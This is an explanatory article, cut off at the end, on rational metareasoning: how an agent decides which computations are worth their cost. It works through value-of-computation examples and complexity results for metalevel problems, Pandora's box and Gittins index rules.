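# Choosing what to compute: why the exact value of a computation is intractable, and how far short-sighted estimates go

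## What does it mean to choose a computation, and when is one worth its cost?

Rational metareasoning is the branch of decision theory and artificial intelligence concerned with how an agent should use its limited thinking. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Because thinking takes time, energy or money, the agent has to decide which calculations to run, in what order, and when to stop and act on the results. Rational metareasoning treats each calculation as an action, which is worth taking if the better decision it may lead to justifies the time, energy or money it takes.

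The usual example is a program that plays chess or Go. Before each move it explores sequences of possible future moves, then plays the move that looks most promising. There are far too many sequences to explore them all, so classical programs explored in a fixed order to a set depth, skipping branches that could not affect the result. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, point out that this wastes effort by following some sequences to great depth when they are hopeless, or so predictable that looking deeper reveals nothing. The program would play better moves with the same amount of exploration if it focused on sequences whose outcomes could help it choose.

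Suppose the program is choosing among three moves. One gives away the queen for nothing, and the other two look about equal. A deeper look at the queen blunder would almost certainly confirm that it is a blunder, and so would not change the program's move. A deeper look at either of the other two could easily change it. An exploration that cannot change the move has no value for this decision, even if it reveals a lot about the position.

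So the program has two problems. The base problem, which researchers usually call the object-level problem, is which move to play. The metalevel problem is which line to explore next, and when to stop exploring and play. The same split appears wherever analysis is slow and decisions are urgent. *Learning to select computations* (2017), a paper on how to train programs to make such choices, uses the running example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each simulation gives her a noisy estimate of the damage to one city, and she doesn't have time to run them all. Her base problem is which cities to evacuate, and her metalevel problem is which city to simulate next.

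### From the value of information to the value of computation

Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966 gave decision theorists a way to value a fact before learning it, by comparing how well they expect to decide with the fact and without it. J. E. Matheson applied this idea to computation in 1968, since the result of a calculation is also unknown to the agent beforehand. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search on this principle. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally before they act.

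The idea came back in the 1980s, when AI researchers began to use probability and decision theory seriously. Eric Horvitz wrote in 1987 about reasoning under limited computational resources, and several others published on the same theme the next year. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formulated the metalevel problem as a sequence of decisions, with an explicit model of what each computation might return. With such a model, a program can estimate what a computation is worth before running it. They applied the method to Othello, with results that Hay and colleagues describe as encouraging. Furcy (1999), in an outline of one chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, highlights the claim that knowledge about how to think reduces to knowledge about how the base decision procedure behaves, such as how often a deeper search changes the choice made by a shallow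 one, and so is not a special kind of knowledge.

Meanwhile, a separate line of work had developed around Go. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, an algorithm for controlling Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing out many randomised games from them. UCT chooses each playout with a rule from the theory of bandit problems, where a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the good ones while losing as little as possible. In *Selecting Computations*, which first appeared in 2012, Hay and colleagues argue that this theory is wrong for choosing simulations. Every pull of a slot machine wins or loses money, so the gambler should avoid machines that look poor. A simulated game usually takes the same amount of computation whether the move is good or bad, and only the real move at the end counts. A bandit rule therefore explores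 weak-looking moves too little. It also doesn't determine when to stop simulating, because the theory assumes that the gambler plays for ever.

### The metalevel Markov decision process

Hay and colleagues use a Markov decision process instead of the bandit. This is the standard mathematical model for making choices one after another. The model specifies the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, and the reward for each step. The process is metalevel because its states describe the agent's beliefs instead of the outside world.

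The starting point is a probability model. There are $k$ actions in the base problem with utilities $U_1, \ldots, U_k$, which the agent does not know, and a collection of possible computations whose results it does not know either. The utilities and the results are correlated, which is why running a computation teaches the agent anything about its options. The metalevel Markov decision process then has these parts:

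- The states are belief states. Formally, a state $s$ is the list of results so far, beginning with the empty list. The list is enough, because together with the probability model it fixes how good the agent should think each action is. In simple cases it shrinks to a few counts, such as how many simulations of each action succeeded and how many failed.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus "stop".
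- Running a computation moves the agent to a new belief state, with the new result added to the list. The probability of each result is whatever the agent's current beliefs imply. "Stop" ends the process.
- Each computation earns a reward of $-c$, where $c$ is its cost. Stopping earns $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, where $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of action $i$ given the results in $s$. An agent that stops will take whichever action looks best, so the reward is the expected utility of that action.

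The last reward is the one the agent expects, not the one it receives. As *Learning to select computations* notes, the two agree on average as long as the agent's model is unbiased, and the expected reward is less noisy. The fixed cost $c$ is a simplification, since a minute of thought does more harm when a tornado is an hour away than when it is a day away. A modeller can represent a deadline by including the time, or the total cost so far, in the state.

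A metalevel policy is a rule that names, for every belief state, the next computation or "stop". Adding up the rewards gives its value. If the policy runs $N$ computations before it stops, and $S_N$ is the belief state it stops in, then

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right].$$

A policy's value is the expected utility of the action it ends in, minus the expected cost of its computations. Both $N$ and $S_N$ are uncertain in advance, because what the agent computes next depends on what it has found so far. The optimal policy has the highest value from every belief state.

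*Learning to select computations*, following Russell and Wefald, defines the value of computation (VOC) as the expected improvement in decision quality from performing a computation and "continuing optimally", minus the cost of the whole optimal sequence. In the notation above, it is the value of running computation $E$ now and following the optimal policy from then on, minus $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, the value of stopping at once. The optimal policy therefore runs the computation with the highest VOC if that VOC is above zero, and otherwise stops and acts.

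The value of perfect information sets a ceiling on all of this. It is the expected gain if someone removed every uncertainty about the actions for free:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s).$$

No computation can be worth more than perfect information, because thinking can at most reveal the truth. Hay and colleagues use this to show that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$, the cost of each computation. An optimal agent never does worse than stopping at once, so the total cost it expects from computing cannot exceed the gain it expects. It follows that an optimal agent eventually stops with probability one.

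### One simulation, worked through

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A is worth exactly 0.5. Action B's value is its success rate, which is unknown. The agent initially considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, so B's expected value is also 0.5. The only computation available is to simulate B, and each simulation ends in success or failure. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, B's expected value is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, a standard result for a uniform starting belief.

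The first simulation succeeds with probability 1/2. B's expected value then rises to 2/3 and the agent will choose B. If the simulation fails, B's expected value drops to 1/3 and the agent will choose A, which is still worth 1/2. The expected value of the best action after the simulation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{7}{12}.$$

The simulation raises the expected value of the choice from 1/2 to 7/12. It is worth running if it costs less than the difference, 1/12 or about 0.083.

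The gain of 1/12 comes entirely from being able to choose A if the simulation of B fails. The simulation doesn't raise B's estimated value on average, since half of 2/3 plus half of 1/3 is still 1/2. If A were worth 0.7 instead, one simulation followed by a choice would gain nothing, because even a success would raise B's estimate only to 0.667 and the agent would still pick A.

The threshold of 1/12 is also exact. In a problem of this kind, where the known action is worth $\lambda$ and the agent has already run $n$ simulations, Hay and colleagues show that the next simulation taken alone adds at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, this bound is 1/12 at the start, then 1/16, then 1/20, and so on. If a simulation costs 1/12 or more, no later one would be worth its cost either, so the agent should choose straight away.

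Now suppose each simulation costs only $c = 0.01$. An agent that simulates once and then acts expects a net gain of $0.083 - 0.01 = 0.073$. If the first simulation succeeds, the estimate for B rises to 2/3. A second success would raise it to 3/4, and the agent would still choose B. A failure would lower it to 1/2, level with A, and the agent would have no reason to switch. A second simulation therefore has no value by itself. But there is a 1/3 chance that it fails and leaves the two actions tied, and from a tie one more simulation adds 1/20, or 0.04 after its cost. A 1/3 chance of gaining 0.04 is worth about 0.013, which is more than the 0.01 cost of the second simulation, so the agent should run it.

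Working through every branch in the same way, from the last useful simulation back to the first, gives the optimal policy for this cost. The agent keeps simulating until successes and failures differ by two or it has run five simulations. It runs 2.8 simulations on average, and its net gain of 0.077 is the VOC of the first simulation. Simulating once and stopping gains 0.073, so looking further ahead adds only about 0.004 here.

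Perfect information would be worth more. If the agent could learn B's rate outright, it would take A when the rate was below 0.5 and B when it was above. Each case happens half the time, and B's rate averages 0.75 in the second, so the expected payoff is 0.625, a gain of 0.125. Dividing that gain by the cost of a simulation gives an upper limit of 12.5 on the average number of simulations, and the formula $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ from Hay and colleagues gives a hard maximum of 22. The true average is 2.8 and the true maximum is 5, both far below these limits. The limits are easy to calculate but loose because they ignore most of the problem.

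The number of simulations an optimal agent might run does not always have an upper limit. Hay and colleagues show this by changing the example so that B's rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Everything the agent knows about B then depends on the difference between successes and failures. When the cost per simulation is low enough, the optimal agent continues as long as that difference is $-1$, 0 or 1, and chance can keep it there for any number of rounds. Long runs become exponentially unlikely, but no number of simulations guarantees that the agent will have stopped. The agent's expected simulation cost never exceeds what the decision is worth, but an unlucky agent's actual cost can, even if it makes the right choice at every step.

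### Why AI developers would want a system to choose

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against the proposal to keep AI safe by building only "tools", systems that answer questions and leave all action to people. He thinks agents will beat tools even at answering questions, because choosing what to compute is itself a kind of action, and a system that learns to do it well gets more from the same resources. A neural network can learn which parts of its input deserve attention, how long to keep computing on a hard case, and when to consult an outside memory. He expects an image classifier that adapts its amount of computation to reach a given accuracy faster than one that runs a fixed number of steps, partly because, as with the queen blunder, most cases are nowhere near a decision boundary and extra work on them changes nothing. He also offers what he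 calls a trivial proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, given enough data to learn when acting does not help, because it can always imitate the tool by declining to act. He concedes that such systems are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. A network trained only to minimise errors will also spend as long as it can on every problem, so its designers must penalise it for each step. This penalty plays the role of the cost $c$, and its right size depends on the price of the hardware and on how much people value the answers.

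Branwen's systems learn these choices through training, whereas the theory requires calculating the VOC of each available computation. This is difficult because the VOC is defined by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterward. Finding that the first simulation of B was worth 0.077 required knowing what the agent should do after every result it might see, up to five simulations deep. That took only a few lines of arithmetic because there was one uncertain action and one kind of computation. A Go program has dozens of candidate moves and can run thousands of simulations. Valuing its first simulation exactly would require knowing the best continuation after every possible sequence of results. Most working systems avoid this by valuing each computation as if it were the last.

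## How hard is it to choose computations optimally?

Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, gives reasons to think that faster computers would not remove the need for short-sighted estimates of a computation's value. A method counts as fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, so a method whose running time doubles with each extra action is not fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as drawing up a timetable. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include planning many moves ahead against an opponent or against chance. Nobody has found a fast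 method for any NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problem or proved that none exists, but most researchers expect that none does.

Researchers usually prove that a problem is hard by reduction. They show how to rewrite any example of a known hard problem as an example of the new one, so a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) does this for three decisions that most metareasoning systems have to make in some form.

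### Dividing time among several problems

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer gets better the longer it runs. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. At midnight it has the next day's orders, and by 5 a.m. it needs a route for each city. It has default routes, which an anytime algorithm can improve, and it knows exactly how much money each extra hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all six on the third city and save 4. The company therefore can't build the six-hour plan by adding an hour to the five-hour one.

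The reduction starts from the knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether some selection of items fits within a weight limit $C$ and is worth at least $V$. Each item becomes a routing problem. If the item weighs 3 and is worth 4, the algorithm achieves nothing on that problem for the first three minutes, then saves one unit a minute for four minutes, then stops improving. The question is whether the company can save $V$ in $C + V$ minutes. Saving $V$ takes $V$ productive minutes, which leaves $C$ minutes for the unproductive starts. The company therefore has to find problems whose starts fit into $C$ minutes and whose savings reach $V$, which is the knapsack problem. Even though the company can predict everything perfectly, the time-division problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed division is quick to check.

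Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that the result is weaker than it may sound. Knapsack problems are only hard when the numbers in them are very large. If the company divides its time in whole minutes, it can fill in a table with a row for each city and a column for each of the 300 minutes, and read off the best plan. Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean showed in 1994 that the problem is also easy if every performance profile (the curve of savings against computing time) is concave, so that each minute saves no more than the one before. The company can then give each minute to whichever city is improving fastest. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that real profiles are concave throughout. Many algorithms have a setup phase with no improvement, and a route-finding program that has stalled while swapping two legs of a route at a time may start gaining again when it switches to swapping three.

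### Choosing which action to evaluate

The other two problems involve uncertainty about what a computation will return. In the first, a mining robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all.

| Site | Metal | Chance that it is there | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The tests at B and C are always right, and the test at A is right 14 times out of 15. The robot has five units of time, which is enough for two tests. The same mathematics applies to a program with time for two calculations.

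The best plan is to test B first. If there is silver, the robot should test A next, because only gold is worth more than silver. A positive test at A raises the value of digging there to 10/3, slightly more than the silver's value of 3. If there is no silver, the robot should test C, because an even chance of copper is now worth more than a small chance of gold. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, more than any two tests chosen in advance. The best such pair, B and C, is worth 2.25, and A and B are worth 2.23.

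Branching gains little here, but it makes plans very large. A full plan has to name the next test for every sequence of results, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of tests. Conitzer and Sandholm ask only which action the agent should evaluate first, so that the problem isn't hard merely because its answer takes long to write down. They prove that this is NP-hard, even when each action allows at most one test and every test result is $-1$, 0 or 1.

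Their reduction again starts from the knapsack problem, but it avoids branching. One action is worth 0 for certain. Each of the others has a tiny chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth $-1$. The agent would never take one of these risky actions untested, and once a test reveals a 1 it has no reason to continue. Its problem is therefore to choose a set of tests that fits into its time and gives the best chance of at least one success. Because each test's chance of success is tiny, the chance of at least one success is very nearly the sum of the individual chances. A test that takes time $c_i$ and has a chance proportional to $v_i$ therefore behaves like an item with weight $c_i$ and value $v_i$. To turn this into a question about the first test, Conitzer and Sandholm add a very short test that belongs in any good set, and one long test that uses up all the time. They set the long test's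 chance of success so that starting with the short test is optimal only if the knapsack problem has a solution. They could not show that the general version of this problem is in NP, and they suggest that it may be PSPACE-complete.

### Choosing tests to find out the state of the world

In the third problem, the agent has one unknown to settle and several ways to investigate it. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any mistake destroys the robot, so it will descend or jump only if it is certain. It has three tests. If the gap is a staircase, checking whether the robot is indoors proves this half of the time. Otherwise the check reveals nothing. Dropping an object and listening for it to land rules out either the canyon or the staircase.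 Looking for a way around the gap sometimes rules out the canyon.

If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other test can settle the question alone. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object. If it hears the object land, it should then check whether it is indoors. Otherwise, it should look for a way around. This plan is worth 5/12, but starting with either of the other tests is worth 1/3.

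Conitzer and Sandholm first prove that this problem is NP-hard when each state of the world allows only one answer to each test. Suppose that only one state is worth anything, and that each test, if that state is the true one, rules out a particular group of the others. To be certain that it is the true state, the agent must find a few tests that together rule out all the others. This is the set cover problem, which is known to be hard.

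The general problem, where chance decides between several possible answers, is PSPACE-hard. The proof is a reduction from a game against nature, in which the player sets one variable in a logical formula to true or false, nature sets the next at random, and they take turns until every variable has a value. The game's decision problem is whether the player can make the formula true with probability at least 1/2. In the reduction, the agent's choice between two tests at each turn represents the player's move, and the random answer represents nature's. Each answer rules out the states representing the parts of the formula that the two moves satisfied. The agent identifies the one remaining state with any value only if every part of the formula is satisfied. Extra states with very large values force the agent to take the turns in the right order. Planning the tests is therefore as hard as planning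 the game. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this the most significant result in their paper.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied how the difficulty depends on the way the unknowns are connected. Their example is a network of temperature sensors that must save energy by taking few readings. A single sensor is easy to schedule if its temperatures form a chain, in which each hour depends directly only on the hours next to it. A reading at noon then makes the morning readings irrelevant to the afternoon. Because each reading splits the day into two separate problems, an algorithm can solve the short stretches first and combine them. Choosing at most $B$ readings from $n$ possible times takes about $n^3B/6$ steps, or about 11,500 for five readings in a day of 24 hours. Krause and Guestrin also give an exact algorithm for plans in which the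 choice of the next reading depends on the results of earlier ones.

This no longer holds if even two sensors have temperatures that influence each other. Choosing the best readings is then complete for a class called $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which contains the problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a device that counts solutions instantly. Researchers believe that $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete problems are much harder than NP-complete ones.

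In some models, even calculating the value of a given set of observations is too hard. One is the naive Bayes model, which has one hidden cause and several signs that are independent once the cause is fixed, like an illness and its symptoms. The value of 30 yes-or-no tests in such a model is an average over about a billion patterns of results. Krause and Guestrin prove that calculating this value is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and that no fast method can approximate it to within any constant factor unless P = NP.

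### A price instead of a deadline

Conitzer and Sandholm's agents all have a fixed amount of time, but the metalevel Markov decision process has no deadline and instead subtracts $c$ for each computation. They left the complexity of this version as a question for future research, so their theorems don't directly settle it.

Without a deadline, there may be no last computation from which to work backwards. In the example from Hay and colleagues, B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. If each simulation of B costs 0.005, the optimal agent stops when successes and failures differ by two. Starting from a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$ (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but the argument is unaffected), so no fixed number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough. The agent needs 3.6 simulations on average,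 but about one run in 1,500 is still tied after 18. By then the simulations have cost 0.09, more than the 0.083 that perfect information was worth at the start.

It should still continue, because it can't recover the 0.09 and a tie returns it to its starting position, where the expected net gain from carrying on is 0.032. The lack of a last step does little harm in this problem because the belief state is a single number. When the belief state keeps growing, anyone calculating the optimal policy has to cut the calculation off somewhere and accept an error.

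The problem is easy if there is one uncertain action and its rate could be anything between 0 and 1, because the number of simulations has a limit. In the earlier example, where the limit was 22, there are only 276 combinations of successes and failures, and a program can work through them from the last to the first. The running time grows with $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the cost of a simulation, so halving $c$ roughly quadruples the work, which is still very little. Hay and colleagues recommend this method when $c$ is high or the decision is critical.

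This does not extend to many uncertain actions. If an agent could simulate each of 25 actions up to 22 times, there would be about $10^{61}$ belief states. An exact solution would need a way to treat the actions separately.

### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman found a problem in 1979 where this is possible. An agent faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize of unknown value, drawn from a distribution the agent knows, and each costs something to open. The agent can open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but can keep only one prize, from a box it has opened.

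Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which an agent has already opened a box containing 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. Each costs 1 to open. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which would gain it 1 on average, against 0.6 for box 2. But it can open the other box if the first is empty. Starting with box 1 is then worth 11.3 in total and starting with box 2 is worth 11.4, so the agent should open box 2 first. The loss from the short-sighted choice is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

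Weitzman's solution gives each box a score that depends on that box alone, which researchers call an index. The agent asks how large a prize it would need to have in hand for opening the box to be exactly not worth the cost. For a box with prize $v$ and cost $c$, the index $G$ is the solution of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(v - G, 0)\right] = c.$$

For box 1 this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(14 - G) = 1$, so $G = 12$. For box 2 it gives $\tfrac{1}{5}(18 - G) = 1$, so $G = 13$. The optimal rule is to open the unopened box with the highest index and to stop when the best prize found so far exceeds every remaining index. Here the rule opens box 2 first.

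A shorter way to calculate the value of the whole search is to cap each box's prize at its index and take the average of the largest capped prize. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) credits this method to Kleinberg and colleagues. In the example, the capped prize is 13 with probability 1/5 for box 2, 12 with probability 1/2 for box 1, and 10 for the open box. The average of the largest is $0.2 \times 13 + 0.8 \times (0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 10) = 11.4$, which matches the value found by following every branch.

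John Gittins had found the same kind of rule in the 1970s for a much wider family of problems. In Scully and Terenin's general form, the agent has several separate processes and chooses one to advance at each step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always advances the process with the highest index. Boxes can reveal their contents in several stages, so the rule covers an agent that must finish a long calculation about an action before taking it. However, the processes must not influence each other, and there must be only one way to advance each of them.

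### Taking a box without opening it

An agent that chooses computations usually breaks the second of these conditions. A chess program can play a move it has not analysed, just as a student can accept a place at a college without visiting it. The agent can then either open a box or take it unopened, and which is better depends on the other boxes.

Hay and colleagues give a small example in which no index works. Action 1 is worth $-1.5$ or 1.5 with equal probability, so 0 on average. Action 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, so 1 on average. Action 3 has a known value. The agent can observe the true values of actions 1 and 2, one at a time, and each observation subtracts 0.2 from its total reward.

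Suppose action 3 is worth 0. Without observing anything, the agent would take action 2 and expect 1.

- If it observes action 1 first, it finds 1.5 half of the time and takes it. Otherwise it takes action 2 unobserved, which is worth 1. The average is 1.25, or 1.05 after the cost, for a net gain of 0.05.
- If it observes action 2 first, it finds 1.75 half of the time and takes it. Otherwise it has found 0.25, and should pay to observe action 1, which is worth $(1.5 + 0.25)/2 - 0.2 = 0.675$. The average is 1.2125, or 1.0125 after the cost of the first observation, for a net gain of 0.0125.

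Now suppose action 3 is worth 1, so that the agent has a good alternative to fall back on.

- If it observes action 1 first and finds $-1.5$, it should now pay to observe action 2 as well, which is worth $(1.75 + 1)/2 - 0.2 = 1.175$. Overall it expects $(1.5 + 1.175)/2 - 0.2 = 1.1375$, for a net gain of 0.1375.
- If it observes action 2 first and finds 0.25, it should pay to observe action 1, which is worth $(1.5 + 1)/2 - 0.2 = 1.05$. Overall it expects $(1.75 + 1.05)/2 - 0.2 = 1.2$, for a net gain of 0.20.

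The agent should observe action 1 first when action 3 is worth 0, and action 2 first when action 3 is worth 1. The order switches when action 3 is worth 0.4. Actions 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so a score calculated from each of them alone would rank them the same way and be wrong in one case.

The reversal happens because the agent may take action 2 without observing it. If the agent had to observe an action before taking it, this would be an ordinary Pandora's box problem with indices of 1.1 for action 1 and 1.35 for action 2, and the agent would always observe action 2 first. With action 3 worth 0, starting with action 1 would then be worth 0.95. Being allowed to skip the second observation saves 0.2 half of the time, which raises the value of starting with action 1 to 1.05, above the 1.0125 from starting with action 2.

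The economist Laura Doval brought this version of the problem to wider attention in 2018 and showed that what an agent finds in one box can change the order in which it should open the others. Its difficulty was unknown until 2022, when Fu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard, even if every prize is 0, 1/2 or 1. If every prize is 0 or 1, the problem has a fast exact solution. The hardness result largely answers the question that Conitzer and Sandholm had left open, because the agent here pays for each inspection and has no deadline.

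Their proof also shows that finding the best order can be hard by itself. Some optimal policy always has a simple form, in which the agent picks a group of boxes, an order for them and a threshold for each. It opens them in order until a prize reaches its threshold, and then switches to Weitzman's rule for all the remaining boxes. If no prize reaches its threshold, it takes the last box in the group without opening it. In Fu and colleagues' examples, the group and the thresholds are obvious and only the order is left to find. One box has a high index and a high cost. The agent would like to leave this box until last, so that it can take it unopened and save the cost, but if it finds a prize of 1/2 elsewhere, it would want to open this box before any other that remains. Finding the best balance between these aims amounts to dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums,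 which is a known NP-hard problem.

Close approximations exist. An agent gets at least half of the best possible payoff by using the better of two simple policies, Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average value without opening anything. A method published in 2008 guarantees 80%. Fu and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the optimum as the user likes, though it takes longer for closer approximations. Hedyeh Beyhaghi and Linda Cai independently found such a method in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022). *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) gives the first approximation guarantees for agents that have to choose a set of items instead of one.

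Choosing computations is hard for a different reason when several run at once. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) shows that the problem is NP-hard when the agent opens boxes in batches, even with at most three to a batch. In its hard cases, each box fails with probability $1/b$ for some number $b$, so all the boxes in a batch fail with probability one over the product of their numbers. The costs are set so that a batch is worth opening only if this product equals an exact target. Finding a batch worth opening is then NP-hard. Approximation is hard too, because a method that guaranteed any fixed share of the best possible gain would have to find such a batch.

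### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems all concern the hardest examples of a problem, which may be rare in practice. The long shots in Conitzer and Sandholm's second proof need probabilities more finely tuned than any real robot would encounter, and their time-division problem is easy to solve when time is divided into whole minutes. Conitzer and Sandholm write that they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. The results show only that it is not always feasible to compute the policies decision theory recommends. A system may still find the best computation quickly in most of the cases it encounters, or a nearly best one in all of them.

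A common approximation is to choose observations greedily, always adding the one that helps most given those already chosen. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) builds on a theorem by George Nemhauser and colleagues. The theorem shows that if extra observations never hurt and each helps less the more the agent already has, a greedy choice of a fixed number of observations that use equal resources achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But an observation's value for a decision doesn't always shrink as the agent gathers more. For the robot at the gap, dropping an object and looking for a way around are each worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 1/12 because they can prove that the gap is a hole.

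Experiments suggest that greedy choices are often nearly as good as optimal ones, but not always. On temperature data from an office building, Krause and Guestrin's optimal schedules reduced uncertainty by several percent more than greedy ones when they used fewer than about half of the 24 possible readings. With many readings, the two performed almost equally well. The gap was larger in a task that involved asking an expert about the boundaries of certain regions of DNA, where the optimal method's classification error after six questions was 25% lower than the greedy method's.

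Index rules can also work well where no theorem supports them. Bayesian optimisation looks for the best settings for a system that is slow or expensive to test, such as the training settings of a machine-learning model, by trying one setting at a time. Scully and Terenin point out that this is a Pandora's box problem in which opening one box gives information about the others, so the index rule's guarantee no longer holds. They report tests by Xie and colleagues in which an index rule matched or beat most of its competitors.

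Conitzer and Sandholm end by listing research directions that follow from their results, including exact methods that are usually fast, exact methods for special cases, and approximate methods that are always fast. The last direction is "meta-metareasoning", or algorithms that control how much time an agent spends choosing its computations. This is a third decision problem, after choosing an action and choosing computations, and the theory does not rule out further levels.

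## Is deciding what to compute harder than solving the problem itself?

Researchers often defend short-sighted estimates by saying that the metalevel problem is harder than the base problem. Sometimes it clearly is, because choosing a few tests to run can be harder than running them all. Suppose an agent can run 40 tests to identify the state of the world, each test takes one step, and the state determines the result of every test. With no deadline, the agent can run all 40 and learn everything they can reveal. With time for only ten, it must choose among about 850 million groups of ten, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing well is NP-hard.

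Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, later proved that the metalevel problem is at most polynomially harder than the base problem, which means that the extra work grows no faster than a fixed power of the original work. This result and the earlier one are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because the agents in them have different choices to make.

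### Thinking as one of the agent's moves

Lin and colleagues study agents that plan while the world around them changes. For example, a Mars rover finds a better route the longer it computes, but computing uses power and a sandstorm is approaching. Hay and colleagues' agent acts only once, after it stops thinking, whereas the rover can think, move, and think again in a new place, where the downside of thinking may be larger or smaller.

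The base problem is a Markov decision process in which every action has a cost and the agent wants to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. One action, "no operation" (NOP), is to idle while the planner runs. In some problems NOP leaves the agent where it is and adds a cost for the time. In others the agent's state changes while it idles, as when a wave carries a boat.

The planner can be any program that solves such problems. Lin and colleagues represent it as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which passes through a series of configurations, each a complete snapshot of the machine's memory and its place in the program. They assume that the machine uses no randomness, that it eventually halts, and that the agent can pause it after any instruction and instantly read off a recommended action for any state of the world.

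The metalevel problem then has these parts:

- A state is a pair $(s, \chi)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $\chi$ is the planner's current configuration.
- In each state the agent has two options. It can choose NOP, which advances the planner by one instruction while the world changes as it does when the agent idles. Or it can take the action that the planner currently recommends, which changes the world and leaves the planner paused.
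- Each option costs whatever it costs in the base problem. There is no separate price $c$ for computing.
- The agent has finished when the world reaches the goal, whatever the planner's configuration.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem shows that this is another Markov decision process of the same kind as the base problem, as long as the planner ends with a plan that is certain to reach the goal. The best choice between thinking and acting therefore depends only on the current pair, not on how the agent reached it.

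The second theorem gives the polynomial limit. The metalevel problem is built by running the planner until it halts, recording every configuration it passes through, and pairing each configuration with each state of the world. Linear programming, a standard method, then solves the problem in time polynomial in its size. The number of pairs is only the product of the number of configurations and the number of states, so a grid of 10,000 cells and a planner that halts after a million instructions give ten billion pairs.

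The third theorem is that the metalevel problem is P-complete. A problem is P-complete if a fast method solves it and every other problem with a fast method converts into it easily, even on many machines working in parallel. Ordinary Markov decision processes are P-complete too. To prove the theorem, Lin and colleagues take any base problem and add a chain of extra states before its start, linked by free NOPs. The chain is long enough for the planner to finish. The agent passes along it, thinking at no cost, and arrives at the original start with an optimal plan, so the optimal cost of the metalevel problem equals the optimal cost of the base problem. Solving one therefore solves the other. (The chain also lengthens the problem that the planner has to read, so Lin and colleagues define a planner that recognises the chain and skips it.)

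### Why the theorems don't help the rover

Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical" despite these results, for three reasons.

Solving the metalevel problem still takes appreciably more computation than solving the base problem. The increase is polynomial, which complexity theorists consider small, but it matters to a rover in a sandstorm, which has to divide its time between planning its route and deciding how to plan it.

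Constructing the metalevel problem may also require solving the base problem first. In the proof, the construction involves running the planner until it halts. An agent that did this would already have its finished plan, and would have done all the computation it was trying to decide whether to do. There may be a construction that takes less computation, but this isn't guaranteed without further assumptions about the planner.

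The theorems also assume that the agent knows its planner's future configurations. A real agent does not, so it would have to learn how the planner behaves by trial and error, which is a harder problem and requires running the planner even more.

### Two ways of measuring difficulty

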